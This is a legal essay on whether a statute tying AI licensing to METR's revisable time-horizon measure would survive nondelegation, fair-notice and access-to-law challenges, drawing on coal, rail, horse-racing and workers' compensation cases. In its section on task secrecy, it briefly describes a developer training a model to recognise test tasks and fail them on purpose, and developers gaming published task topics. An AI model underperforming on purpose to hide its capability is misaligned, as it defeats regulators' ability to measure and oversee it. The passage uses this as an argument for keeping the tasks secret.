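A statute that followed METR's revisions would be new for AI, but US courts have ruled on similar arrangements in coal mining, rail travel, horse racing and workers' compensation. Federal courts mostly ask whether a public agency can reject what the private body decides. The dynamic form of the example clause gives nobody that power, so a developer could bring a serious constitutional challenge. State courts have ruled on statutes worded much more like the clause, and they disagree with each other.

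### Coal prices and the need for a public decision

The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the federal rule to two coal cases. *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936) concerned a statute that based miners' minimum wages and maximum hours on agreements between the largest coal producers and the mine workers. Smaller producers had to follow terms their competitors had negotiated. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" and held that it denied the smaller producers due process.

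METR does not sell AI models, so it does not compete with OpenAI the way the large mines in *Carter Coal* competed with the small ones. The case would be a bigger obstacle to a law that used a capability measure run by Anthropic or Google. But METR carries out assessments inside AI companies, and a developer that had refused it access might argue that METR favoured the others.

Congress rewrote the coal law, and the Supreme Court upheld part of the new version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940). Boards of producers could still propose minimum prices, but a federal commission could "approve, disapprove, or modify" them. The boards therefore "function[ed] subordinately" to the commission, which had authority over them. Federal courts still use this test of subordination.

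On a plain reading, the dynamic clause fails this test. When METR's January 2026 revision raised GPT-5's figure above three hours, the clause would have required a licence without any official agreeing to the new method. A licensing agency would have processed OpenAI's application, but the clause would not have let it keep the old figure.

The test applies only if METR is a private body. Courts often consider whether the government created an organisation by statute to serve public objectives and whether it permanently appoints a majority of the directors. No statute created METR and the government does not choose its directors, so a court would almost certainly treat it as private. A dynamic reference to a document by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, like Colorado's and Texas's, would raise a different and usually easier question because the Institute is a federal agency.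 For such agencies, courts ask only whether Congress has supplied an "intelligible principle" to guide them, and the Supreme Court has applied that standard generously.

### Adopting rules that don't exist yet

Defenders of a dynamic reference can cite *United States v. Sharpnack* (1958). A 1948 federal statute made conduct on military bases and similar federal land a crime if the surrounding state's law made it a crime at the time. Prosecutors charged Sharpnack under a 1950 Texas law for acts at an air base in Texas. The Supreme Court held that Congress could adopt a state law that had not yet been written. It reasoned that Congress had made a continuing decision to keep the law on federal land the same as the law around it, and could have achieved the same effect by readopting each state's laws every year.

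*Sharpnack* approved an openly dynamic reference, and did so in a criminal case. But the outside lawmaker was an elected legislature whose laws applied mainly to its own voters. Texans who disliked the 1950 law could vote against the legislators who passed it. METR's researchers are not elected, and METR has no licensing duty to meet when it makes the test stricter.

Another defence is that METR would only report a fact, while Congress decided what followed from it. *Currin v. Wallace* (1939) gives this some support. Congress had written inspection rules for tobacco markets that applied to a market only if two-thirds of voting growers approved. The Court held that the growers were not making law, because their vote only determined whether Congress's rules took effect.

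That reasoning fits a case in which METR runs a fixed set of tasks on a new model and reports the result. It fits the January revision less well. The growers could accept or refuse the tobacco rules but could not rewrite them, while METR changed the tasks and so changed what "three hours" meant.

In an older case, *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Taylor* (1908), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let a private group set the measurement itself. The law, an 1893 railway safety act, gave the American Railway Association 90 days to choose the standard height of the drawbars that connect freight cars. But the association made a single choice and had no general power to keep changing the legal height. The decision therefore gives stronger support to a law that asks METR to propose a method a single time than to one that follows every later version.

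### Amtrak's measures of punctuality

The Amtrak litigation involved a law built much like the example clause. A 2008 statute required Amtrak, the passenger rail company, and the Federal Railroad Administration to develop measures of train performance together. A federal board could investigate if a train's on-time performance averaged below 80% for two consecutive quarters. The board could order a freight railroad to pay damages if the railroad had caused the delays by failing to give Amtrak's trains priority. Congress set the 80% threshold itself, but Amtrak and the agency's definition of "on time" affected which railroads were at risk.

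A 2008 federal law directed Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration to jointly develop measures of passenger train performance, with an arbitrator to decide if they could not agree. The federal appeals court in Washington struck down the arrangement in 2013, reasoning that Congress cannot give regulatory power to a private company. The Supreme Court set that decision aside in 2015 because Amtrak was not private for this purpose. The government had created it, controlled its board and supervised its budget.

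The appeals court struck down the law again in 2016, this time because Amtrak had a financial interest in regulating the railroads whose tracks it used. In 2018 the court removed only the arbitrator and upheld the rest of the law. Without the arbitrator, Amtrak could no longer impose a measure that the Federal Railroad Administration opposed.

The example clause would be much safer if a licensing agency had to agree to each change in METR's method. The court accepted the performance measures once a public agency had a real veto, even though Amtrak, a self-interested company, had helped to write them. The parallel isn't exact, because Amtrak, unlike METR, counts as part of the government.

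### Horse racing and the power to change a rule

The horseracing cases show how much power an agency needs over a private body's rules. In 2020 Congress authorised a private nonprofit corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve each rule, but at first it could check only whether the rule was consistent with the statute and existing rules. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC replied that it could not question the Authority's policy.

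The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held in 2022 that the FTC had too little control over the private body's rules. Congress then gave the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" them. Judge Duncan explained in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026) that the amendment cured the rulemaking problem because the FTC no longer had to accept policies it disagreed with. The court did not object to a private body writing the first draft.

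At least in the Fifth Circuit, an agency would therefore need more than the power to check whether METR had followed its own published procedure. METR could follow that procedure and still add tasks that made the three-hour limit stricter. The agency would also need the power to reject the new tasks as unsuitable for a licensing rule.

Duncan and the other two judges still struck down the Authority's enforcement powers. The Authority could investigate, search premises, issue fines and sue without the FTC's permission. The FTC could review a fine afterwards, but by then the Authority had done most of the enforcing, and the penalty normally took effect during the review. The FTC had no role when the Authority asked a court for an injunction.

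This part of the ruling would matter little if a government agency issued the AI licences and punished violations. But if the clause refers to METR's published figure, METR decides how the method applies to each model, including whether a suspicious run counts as a failure. A developer could argue that METR was applying the law to an individual company. That argument would be stronger if the developer had to postpone a release while the agency reviewed METR's decision.

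The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite result on enforcement in December 2025, in *State of Oklahoma v. United States*. The Congressional Research Service attributes the difference partly to the kind of challenge. Opponents of the racing law attacked it as invalid in every possible application. The Sixth Circuit thought the FTC could use its rulemaking power to tighten the agency's supervision. The Fifth Circuit answered that an agency cannot rewrite a division of powers that Congress set by statute. As of September 2026, petitions from both sides were pending at the Supreme Court.

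The Fifth Circuit also considered what happens if a private rule takes effect before the agency can change it. The judges regarded this as hypothetical, since the FTC could postpone a rule's effective date, and left the question until a real case arose. OpenAI would have had such a case under the dynamic clause, because GPT-5 would have crossed the limit on the day METR published its revision.

### The 2025 decision on the telephone fund

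*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) is the Supreme Court's most recent decision on private delegation, and it makes the government's position easier to defend. The case concerned a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Telephone companies must pay a share of their revenue into the fund, and a private nonprofit appointed by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs it. Every quarter the nonprofit projects the fund's expenses, adds up the revenue the telephone companies expect and sends both numbers to the FCC. The FCC uses them to calculate the percentage each company pays, which was 25.2% in the first quarter of 2022.

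The challengers said that the company was effectively setting the charge, because the FCC approved whatever it sent. The Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three. The FCC reviews the projections and can revise them before it publishes the percentage. It then has 14 days to change the percentage before it counts as approved. The FCC also appoints the company's directors and approves its budget.

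The majority did not require the FCC to prove its independence by sometimes disagreeing with the company. In a passage that the Congressional Research Service quotes, it said a private recommendation is acceptable if it "cannot go into effect without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given". An agency that approved every METR revision would probably meet this requirement, provided it could have refused. The procedure for toy standards, in which a revision takes effect unless the Consumer Product Safety Commission rejects it within 90 days, also looks fairly secure, because the agency has a chance to stop each change.

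The opinion described the telephone company's work as "just doing arithmetic". METR's correction of March 2026 was close to that, since it only recalculated the figures from existing results. But choosing which tasks represent dangerous capability takes much more judgement, and a court that gave weight to this difference might expect the agency to examine a revision like January's more closely.

The static clause avoids most of this. If Congress adopts the method METR published on 29 January 2026, lawmakers can read it before they vote, and METR cannot change the rule later. If METR kept the tasks secret, it would still have to measure each model, so the argument about applying the law to individuals could still be made. The dynamic clause has both problems. None of these federal cases upheld a private measuring method that could change without a public body's consent, so the defence would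 have to rely mostly on *Sharpnack*.

### Pennsylvania and the "most recent edition"

In workers' compensation cases, state courts have dealt with a measurement method that a private body revises. The American Medical Association (AMA) publishes *Guides to the Evaluation of Permanent Impairment*, which doctors use to express a lasting injury as a percentage. Many states use that percentage to decide how much an injured worker receives, and some of their statutes refer to the latest edition.

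Pennsylvania did so in 1996. Once a worker had received total disability benefits for 104 weeks, the employer could require an examination under the "most recent edition" of the guides. A worker whose impairment was at least 50% could keep total disability benefits for life, while a worker below 50% counted as partially disabled and could receive at most 500 more weeks of benefits. As in the example clause, the legislature set the threshold and a private body wrote the method.

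The guides were in their fourth edition when the law passed. The AMA published a fifth in 2001 and a sixth in 2008, and each became part of Pennsylvania law automatically. Mary Ann Protz, who had injured a knee working for a school district, received a 10% rating under the sixth edition in 2011. She argued that the legislature could not give the AMA the power to change the law by revising its guides.

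An intermediate court agreed in 2015 but tried to save the law by sending the case back for a new rating under the fourth edition. The state's Supreme Court went further in *Protz, M. v. WCAB (Derry SD)* (2017) and struck down the whole provision. Justice David Wecht, who wrote the majority opinion, and McIntyre, a law clerk, later described the case in *Nondelegation in Pennsylvania*, so their account comes from the majority's side. They write that the decision rested on two defects.

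The legislature had given the AMA no policy to follow. The statute did not say whether the guides should be generous or strict, or which aspects of an injury mattered most. It also contained no procedural safeguards. The AMA did not have to hold hearings, accept public comments or give reasons that a court could review, and the doctors who wrote the guides were not public employees whom the state could discipline.

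The dynamic clause has the same defects. It sets a limit of three hours but gives METR no guidance on what kinds of tasks the hours should represent. METR explains its revisions in public, and its researchers answer critics, but the clause would not require either. A Pennsylvania court that followed *Protz* would probably strike the clause down.

The court did not decide that a legislature can never delegate to a private body. Wecht and McIntyre note that the provision lacked an intelligible principle, so it would have failed even if the AMA had been a government agency. A legislature might therefore try to supply one, for example by stating that the test must represent work that could lead to a catastrophe. But Wecht and McIntyre doubt that supplying a principle would have worked for the AMA. The First Amendment limits a state's power to tell a private organisation what to publish, and an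 organisation that publishes guides for the whole country has little reason to take instructions from one state. Congress would have more influence over METR than Pennsylvania had over the AMA, but it would face the same constitutional limit.

A separate opinion in the case, printed in FindLaw's *Mary Ann Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board*, agrees that a law affecting people's substantial rights cannot incorporate future medical texts, "at least" without some continuing legislative or administrative oversight. This suggests that such oversight could be another way to make the law valid. That condition is close to the federal test, although the case arose under Pennsylvania's constitution. Wecht and McIntyre think the state's recent rulings reflect coincidence more than a stricter doctrine, since its courts use many of the same standards as the US Supreme Court.

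### What happened after the law fell

Two months later, Pennsylvania's Commonwealth Court held that *Protz* had removed the legal basis for the entire rating process, LexisNexis' *Pennsylvania* (2017) reported. No other provision let an employer reduce a worker's benefits because of such a rating. Striking down the words that tied the law to the AMA's revisions had also removed the 50% threshold, which the legislature itself had chosen.

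The example clause could fail in the same way. A court might remove "as METR may revise it from time to time" and leave a reference to METR's method, but it would then have to choose an edition. If it thought the legislature would not have wanted an old test, it could strike down the whole licence requirement. Even developers whose models measured far above three hours on every version would then not need a licence. Protz could challenge the law even though her 10% rating was so far below the threshold that a different edition would probably not have changed her result.

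The Commonwealth Court later limited the retroactive effect of *Protz*. LexisNexis' *Pennsylvania* (2020) reported that workers whose cases were pending when *Protz* was decided could benefit from it, but a worker who had last received compensation more than three years earlier could not reopen the case. Under a similar rule, a developer that was already contesting its licence would gain more from a successful challenge than one that had complied without objecting.

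Two state representatives soon introduced House Bill 1840, a narrow repair that Rienzi (2017) called their "legislative fix" in *The Pennsylvania Legislature Responds to Protz*. But the legislature did not restore the ratings until it passed Act 111 in October 2018, so Pennsylvania went 16 months without the process.

Act 111 replaced "most recent edition" with the sixth edition, second printing, of April 2009. Naming the printing was sensible because the AMA had corrected the book after it first appeared. The act also lowered the threshold for total disability from 50% to 35%.

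A federation of trade unions, the Pennsylvania AFL-CIO, argued that the new law still delegated power to the AMA. The Commonwealth Court disagreed in 2019, holding that the legislature could adopt an existing set of standards as its own, even if a private group had written it. The state's Supreme Court affirmed the following year. The court in *Protz* had already accepted this principle, which would also protect the static form of the example clause. But Pennsylvania must pass another law to adopt a later edition.

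### How much the edition mattered

Research that rated the same patients under several editions helps explain the change in Pennsylvania's threshold. Brigham and colleagues published a comparison of 200 cases in the AMA's newsletter in 2010. The average whole-person impairment was 5.5% under the fourth edition, 6.33% under the fifth and 4.82% under the sixth. In a 2018 study of 249 people, Busse and colleagues found a median rating of 7% under the fifth edition and 4% under the sixth.

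The patients' injuries were the same each time, so the edition caused the difference. Part of the fall in ratings came from a deliberate change of principle. Earlier editions often gave a higher rating to someone who had undergone surgery, while the sixth edition follows the principle that treatment should improve a patient's condition and should not increase the rating by itself. Like METR's January revision, this changed what the ratings were meant to measure.

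The averages rose with the fifth edition and fell with the sixth, so workers' chances depended on the year they were examined. In January, METR's figures also rose for some models and fell for others.

Based on the 2010 averages, a 50% rating under the fourth edition corresponds to about 44% under the sixth (50 × 4.82 / 5.5), and a 50% rating under the fifth corresponds to about 38%. The 2018 medians give about 29%. Act 111's 35% threshold lies between these estimates, but if the 2010 study is right, it was lower than necessary to restore the 1996 position. The legislature probably reached it by political compromise rather than calculation.

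These conversions are rough, because most of the patients had ratings far below 50%. A new edition's effect on ratings for minor injuries is weak evidence of its effect on the rating of someone with severe spinal damage. A legislature that wanted to convert METR's three-hour limit would have the same difficulty if most of the re-measured models had results far from three hours.

### States that allowed the reference

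In *Madrid v. St. Joseph Hospital* (1996), New Mexico's Supreme Court upheld a statute's reference to the latest edition of the AMA's guides. The court reasoned that a private body does not make law when it develops a standard for purposes unrelated to the statute that uses it, and that the AMA revises its guides to keep up with medicine, not to change New Mexico's law. The court also thought it reasonable for a legislature to want current medical knowledge without amending the statute for each edition.

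North Dakota's Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge in *McCabe v. North Dakota Workers Compensation Bureau* (1997). A developer defending itself against the dynamic clause would therefore have Pennsylvania's Supreme Court on its side, but New Mexico's and North Dakota's against it. The courts disagree about the private body's role. The New Mexico court saw the AMA as publishing medical knowledge that the legislature had decided to use, while the Pennsylvania court saw it as writing part of the compensation law.

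The Kansas decision, often cited alongside those from these states, is weaker support for a dynamic reference. The Kansas statute named particular editions, the fourth for older injuries and the sixth for injuries from 2015 on. In *Johnson v. U.S. Food Service* (2021), the worker mainly argued that the sixth edition cut compensation so much that the law no longer provided an adequate remedy. The Kansas Supreme Court upheld the statute by reading it to make the guides only a starting point. Competent medical evidence still had to prove the actual impairment, so a doctor could depart from the guides.

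If a licensing authority treated METR's figure in the same way, a revision would matter less, because the authority could decide that GPT-5's true capability had not changed. The example clause doesn't allow this, because it requires a licence whenever the horizon is three hours or more "under METR's method", whatever other evidence shows. A court could read some flexibility into the clause, but would have to stretch the wording further than the Kansas court did.

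### The Texas factors applied to METR

Texas has a more detailed test for private delegations, set out in *Texas Boll Weevil Eradication Foundation v. Lewellen* (1997). The case concerned a private foundation of cotton growers that could charge other growers for a campaign against the boll weevil, a beetle that destroys cotton. The Texas Supreme Court struck down the arrangement and said that private delegations deserve "more searching scrutiny" than public ones. It listed eight factors, and the table applies them to the version of the dynamic clause that uses METR's published figure.

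| Factor | Result for the dynamic clause |
|---|---|
| Can a public body meaningfully review the private body's actions? | No |
| Do the people affected have adequate representation in its decisions? | No; AI developers and the public have no vote |
| Does it only make rules, or also apply them to individuals? | Both, because METR revises the method and measures each model |
| Does it have a financial or personal interest that conflicts with its public function? | No direct one, but METR needs cooperation from the companies it measures |
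| Can it define crimes or impose criminal penalties? | Not under the clause itself |
| Is the power narrow in duration, extent and subject? | Narrow in subject, but unlimited in time |
| Does it have special qualifications? | Yes |
| Has the legislature given it sufficient standards? | No |

The Texas court did not give the factors numerical weights, so the table can't settle how a court would rule. The lack of public review would probably count heavily against the law, as it does in federal cases. METR's expertise is a good reason to consult it, but the AMA's expertise did not stop Pennsylvania's Supreme Court from striking down a law that automatically adopted the AMA's revisions.

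Adding agency review would change the first answer and make several others less important. An agency could invite comments from developers, reject changes that served METR's interests, and hear objections to particular measurements. This would be more practical than asking METR to become a representative body, which would probably slow its research and give AI companies influence over tests of their own products.

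### Independent significance

The reasoning in New Mexico rests on what lawyers call independent significance. A standard has independent significance if its author makes it for the author's own purposes rather than to set legal duties. Under this reasoning, a legislature may attach consequences to events outside its control without giving anyone lawmaking power. For example, a law can tie pensions to a consumer price index without giving the statisticians who calculate the index the power to make pension law.

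METR has a strong claim to independent significance today. It made both the January revision and the March correction for research reasons. No statute used the time horizon then, so neither change could have been an attempt to put GPT-5 or any other model on a particular side of a legal limit.

METR wrote the January method before the law existed, so the law could not have influenced it. A static reference keeps this advantage permanently. Under a dynamic reference, METR would write every later revision knowing that the revision might determine which companies needed a licence.

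A private body's knowledge that its revisions will have legal effects probably does not, by itself, defeat the argument in a court that accepts it. As Wecht and McIntyre point out, the sixth edition of the AMA's guides reports that 44 states require or recommend the guides for measuring injured workers' impairments. The AMA plainly knew that a new edition would change compensation. It probably knew this to some extent in 1996, when New Mexico's court upheld the reference. But the court looked at the purpose of the revisions, and the AMA could foresee their effect on compensation without revising the guides to produce it.

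Still, the AMA example makes the distinction harder to believe. If most jurisdictions use a book to calculate compensation, that is one of the book's main purposes, and the AMA could hardly ignore it when deciding whether surgery should raise a rating. A price index has many uses besides pensions, and statisticians would calculate it in much the same way if no pension depended on it.

METR would fall somewhere between these cases. Researchers and forecasters would keep using time horizons even if a licensing law adopted them, so METR would have scientific reasons for most revisions. But some decisions of little scientific importance would have large legal effects. Under the dynamic clause, for instance, METR's choice not to re-measure GPT-5.1-Codex-Max immediately in January could have determined whether OpenAI needed a licence for it.

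The people making such choices would also come under pressure. A developer could offer METR better access in exchange for postponing a revision, or threaten to sue if METR went ahead. Several reasonable statistical methods give different results, so a researcher who considered a model dangerous might, without being dishonest, prefer one that put it above the limit.

One way to test the argument is to ask whether METR would have made the same change, at the same time, if no law had used its figures. It clearly would have made the March correction. An outsider would find it hard to tell with a new choice of tasks that moved several models across the three-hour mark. The independent significance argument can therefore justify a law at first but become less convincing as more depends on the measure. Courts rarely revisit a statute each time this happens, so the legislature has reason to provide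 some public control from the start.

### Dorf's defence and Larkin's objection

Legal scholars have argued over the same problem, which also arises when one government adopts another's future law. Michael Dorf defended the practice in *Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law* (2008). Dorf accepts that it makes lawmaking less democratic by transferring some power to people outside the political community. But the legislature can repeal the reference whenever it wants, and the benefits may outweigh the loss. The legislature avoids the work of writing and updating its own rules, and it can keep its law consistent with a neighbour's. Many US states, for example, base their income tax on federal definitions, so taxpayers don't have to calculate their income in two unrelated ways.

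Congress's power to repeal is a weaker check in practice than it sounds. If METR changed its method and Congress disliked the result, both houses and the president would normally have to agree on a new statute, and the new method would apply in the meantime. Under a static clause, congressional inaction would instead keep the old method in force, and supporters of the new one would have to get a statute passed.

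Dorf's argument from consistency is also fairly weak as a case for incorporating METR's method. A state that follows the federal tax code spares people a second calculation, but no existing legal duty is based on time horizons, so a licensing law would have nothing to be consistent with. The argument from expertise and effort is stronger. Congress is poorly equipped to design AI tests, whereas METR followed its January 2026 suite, TH1.1, with TH2, which has longer tasks, in November 2026.

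In *The Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law*, Larkin opposes the practice, mainly where it can send someone to prison. Larkin criticizes the Lacey Act, which makes it a federal crime to import plants or animals taken in violation of another country's law, because it lets every foreign government define part of an American crime, although Americans cannot vote for its lawmakers. Larkin also argues that criminal laws must be accessible, understandable and fixed, and invokes the rule against private delegation.

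*United States v. McNab* (2003), a prosecution that Larkin cites, illustrates the risk that an outside authority will change its position. An American court convicted seafood dealers of importing lobsters in violation of Honduran rules. The Honduran government had told American prosecutors that the rules were valid, but after the convictions it took the opposite view. The federal appeals court upheld the convictions, relying on what Honduras had said during the investigation and trial. It reasoned that otherwise a foreign government could undo American convictions by changing its position.

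A METR correction could put a developer in a similar position. Under a twelve-hour limit, Claude Opus 4.6 would have needed a licence only until METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026. If Anthropic had released the model without a licence before the correction, a court following *McNab* might still penalise the company based on the original figure. The dynamic clause adopts METR's later revisions but contains no rule on whether they excuse an earlier violation.

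Larkin's objection applies less directly to a licensing duty enforced by civil penalties than to a crime. Larkin also overlooks that Congress can require an American agency to approve METR's changes before they bind anyone, whereas it would be strange for an agency to approve each fishing rule that Honduras adopts. If an agency had to approve METR's changes, the legislature could still have much of the flexibility that Dorf values, and developers would have an American official to hold responsible for each change.

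## Fair notice, public access and the right to contest a measurement

Requiring an agency to approve each revision of METR's method would mostly solve the private delegation problem. A developer could still complain that it had no way to learn its model's status before release, read the test or dispute the result. These complaints rest on due process, the constitutional rule that government must use fair procedures before it takes away liberty or property. METR is a private group, so it would probably owe developers nothing under this rule. But an agency that fined a developer based on METR's figure would have to defend how METR produced it.

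### Finding out before release

*FCC v. Fox* (2012) is the Supreme Court's main recent decision on rules that change after someone has acted. For years the Federal Communications Commission had not treated a single fleeting swear word on television as indecent. In 2004 it changed this policy, then faulted Fox and ABC for broadcasts that aired before the change. The Court set aside the Commission's rulings for lack of fair notice. A law firm's commentary, *Supreme Court Reiterates That Federal Agencies Must Give Fair Notice*, quotes the Court's principle that "regulated parties should know what is required of them so they may act accordingly".

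The government had said it would not hold the broadcast against Fox when renewing licences. According to FindLaw's summary of the case, that was not enough, because the commission could still count the broadcast as a past offence when setting a later fine, and the finding could damage Fox's reputation with advertisers. In ABC's case, the government cited a 1960 decision that said televising nudes might be unlawful, but the Court held that one isolated statement did not give fair notice.

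Under the dynamic form of the example clause, OpenAI would have known that METR might revise its method, but not that the January 2026 revision would put GPT-5 over the limit. A licensing agency could not make up for that lack of notice by promising leniency. METR's remark in February that it needed longer tasks would also provide little notice of how TH2 would affect a particular model.

The width of METR's confidence intervals is a weaker ground for complaint. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *United States v. Williams* (2008) that a law is vague when people can't tell what fact the government has to prove, not merely because that fact is hard to prove. California's Supreme Court took a similar view of drink-driving in *Burg v. Municipal Court* (1983). Drivers can't sense the exact percentage of alcohol in their blood, but those who have drunk a lot know they risk being over the limit.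 A developer whose model is about as capable as other models measured near three hours has the same kind of warning.

The clause is also vague about whether the central estimate or one end of the interval counts. Anthropic could not determine by testing Claude Opus 4.5 which one the legislature meant, but a drafter can specify it in a few words.

The comparison with drivers also makes the clause look fairer than it is, because a driver can buy a breath tester, while a developer can run only the few public tasks. The companies' internal measures give horizons too different from METR's to be a reliable guide. Even under the static form, which fixes the method permanently, the developer depends on METR to find out whether its model is over the limit.

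### Civil fines and criminal penalties

Courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation than in criminal law. The usual authority is *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), which concerned an Illinois village that required shops to get a licence before selling items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". As the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* recounts, the Supreme Court upheld the ordinance unanimously. It reasoned in part that a business can plan ahead and ask the authorities what a rule means.

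Rice's *Reforming Variable Vagueness* describes how the decision sorts laws into blunt categories. Courts review criminal statutes and laws that may inhibit constitutional rights more strictly. They are more lenient with civil laws, economic regulations, and laws that punish only people who acted knowingly or with some other guilty state of mind.

The example clause is an economic regulation, so with civil fines it would start in the lenient group, but a court might still apply the strict standard. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the Supreme Court applied that standard to a deportation law, although deportation is a civil matter, because the consequence is so severe. A fine of at least $1 million a day, as in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, would give a developer some basis to ask for the same treatment, though losing money is far less severe for a company than deportation is for a person. A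 developer that publishes its model's weights (the values learned in training) for anyone to download might also argue that publishing them is speech. Federal appeals courts have treated computer source code as protected expression, but the status of weights is unsettled.

A legislature could reduce the risk by giving developers a right to an advance ruling. A developer would submit its model before release, and the agency would have to state within a fixed time whether the model needs a licence. This would give developers the chance to seek clarification that *Hoffman Estates* assumes businesses have. Without it, they could ask only METR, which has no duty to answer. Punishing only developers that knew their model was above three hours would also reduce the risk, but it would work less well because it would give developers a reason not to ask METR for a measurement.

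### Models released before a revision

Suppose OpenAI released GPT-5 without a licence in August 2025, when its measured horizon was under three hours, and METR's revision put it over the limit on 29 January 2026. The agency might want to fine OpenAI for the original release or only require a licence for offering the model from January on, which are very different in law.

A fine for the original release would almost certainly fail. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994) that a statute does not attach new consequences to completed acts unless Congress clearly provides for it, and the dynamic clause contains no such provision. If an agency adopted each revision by regulation, *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988) would bar it from making the regulation retroactive without express permission from Congress.

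For crimes, the Constitution bars retroactive punishment, and *Peugh v. United States* (2013) applied that bar to a statute similar to the dynamic clause. The federal statute tells judges to consult the sentencing guidelines in effect on the day of sentencing, and a commission keeps revising those guidelines. When Marvin Peugh committed bank fraud, they recommended 30 to 37 months in prison. By the time of sentencing they recommended 70 to 87, and Peugh received 70. The Supreme Court held that using the later, harsher edition violated the ban on retroactive punishment. A criminal version of the example clause would therefore have to use the METR method in force on the day of release, however the legislature worded it.

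A licence for future sales is much easier to defend, since a law is not retroactive merely because it upsets plans that people made under the old one. OpenAI could comply by applying for a licence or withdrawing the model, but it would need time, and the dynamic clause gives it none. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the appeals court in Washington accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's reading of a rule on toxic chemicals but cancelled the company's $25,000 fine, because nobody reading the rule could have been certain of that interpretation in advance. A court could treat METR's revision the same way, enforcing the new figure from the date OpenAI learned of it and refusing any penalty for the days before.

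This solution doesn't work for models that people have already downloaded. METR has measured several models with public weights, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. If a revision put one of these over the limit, its developer could stop distributing it but couldn't recall existing copies. A licence requirement would then accomplish little, and any penalty would in effect punish the developer for the original release.

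### Access to privately written law

People can't follow a rule they can't read, and several courts have decided whether a private author can restrict access to a document that has become law. Most of these disputes are about price. Standards bodies pay for their work partly by selling the documents, and they have sued people who post free copies.

Peter Veeck bought a model building code for $72 and posted it on a website as the law of two small Texas towns that had adopted it. In *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress* (2002), the Fifth Circuit held that the code, as the towns' law, was in the public domain. The court limited its ruling to model codes that an author writes and promotes for enactment, and distinguished laws that merely refer to an outside standard. METR's method is an outside standard of this kind, since METR did not write it to be law.

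In *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020), the Supreme Court considered notes in Georgia's official code that the publisher LexisNexis had prepared under the supervision of a state commission. Gesmer and Updegrove (2023), in *Nonprofit Copying and Publication of Laws "Incorporated By Reference" is Fair Use*, quote the Court's statement that "all should have free access" to the law's contents. But the Court decided the case on authorship. Nobody can hold copyright in what legislators write as part of their official work, and the Court treated the commission as an arm of the legislature. METR's staff have no such role, so METR would keep its copyright even if Congress adopted its method.

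In more recent cases, courts have left the copyright in place but excused the copying. In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), the appeals court in Washington held that a nonprofit could post standards that regulations had incorporated, because this was fair use, an exception to copyright. The Third Circuit reached a similar result for a commercial website, UpCodes, on 7 April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Third Circuit Lets Site Keep Building Codes Online During Suit*, 2026). According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026), UpCodes had posted ten ASTM standards that Philadelphia made law by adopting a model building code that incorporates them. UpCodes copied the standards whole, including the parts that are not mandatory, and the court found this reasonable because people may need the whole text to understand what they must do.

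The UpCodes ruling is preliminary, and the judges did not decide how much money ASTM loses. They thought the harm was probably limited because ASTM had already replaced nine of the ten standards with newer editions, which UpCodes did not post. That reasoning would not apply to METR's tasks. TH1.1 kept 102 of TH1's tasks unchanged, so publishing the old suite would also have exposed much of the new one.

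These American rulings all protect people who copy a document they already have, so none would oblige METR to hand over a task it has never published. The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), which concerned four harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety, that two nonprofits had asked the European Commission to release. The court held that the standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest therefore required the Commission to disclose them. CEN and CENELEC's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) stresses that the judgment did not affect the copyright. Keeping the copyright is some help to a body that sells documents, but it would not help METR, because a secret test loses its value once people have read it.

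The judgment applies to documents that EU institutions hold. If the Commission made the time horizon an official indicator under the AI Act and obtained a copy of the tasks, someone could request them, citing the judgment. The Commission could answer that a task is a measuring instrument with no legal effect of its own. In the United States, the same request would go through the Freedom of Information Act. Its exemption for confidential commercial information might cover the tasks, but because METR is a nonprofit, whether they count as "commercial" would be open to dispute.

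### Why the tasks are secret

METR's situation is the reverse of ASTM's. METR publishes its written method, code and results free online but keeps most of its tasks private. Before testing an open-weight model, it looks for a hosting company that will store no record of the data, so that the tasks stay private.

The usual reason for keeping the tasks secret is that a model trained on them would score too well. METR has published a short description of every task in HCAST, the collection that supplies much of the suite. Even the published topics help developers raise their scores, as *How to game the METR plot* warned, because a developer can generate similar practice material or buy it from a data vendor.

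A licensing law would reverse this incentive. A developer that wants to avoid the example clause needs a low score, so instead of training its model to do well on the tasks, it might train the model to recognise them and fail. Keeping the tasks secret would then protect the public against hidden ability as well as inflated scores. It also benefits honest developers, because a model accidentally trained on leaked tasks could measure above three hours without being more capable.

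It is therefore hard to argue that a law using METR's suite should require METR to publish it. The strength of the case for access depends on the reason for it. A builder reads a wiring standard to learn how to install the wires, but reading a test task would tell a developer little about its duties, because the task isn't a rule the developer has to follow. Fair notice supports publishing the method, the scoring rules and the kinds of task, but little else.

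Mendelson (2014), in *Private Control over Access to the Law*, gives a different reason, which is harder to answer. The people a regulation protects, such as those who live beside a pipeline, also need to read it to judge whether it is strict enough and to hold the agency to account. Someone worried about dangerous AI might well ask whether "three hours" measures anything dangerous. METR's descriptions partly answer this by showing what the tasks are about, but they don't show whether a particular task is fair, faulty or easy to cheat on.

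### How outsiders could check a secret test

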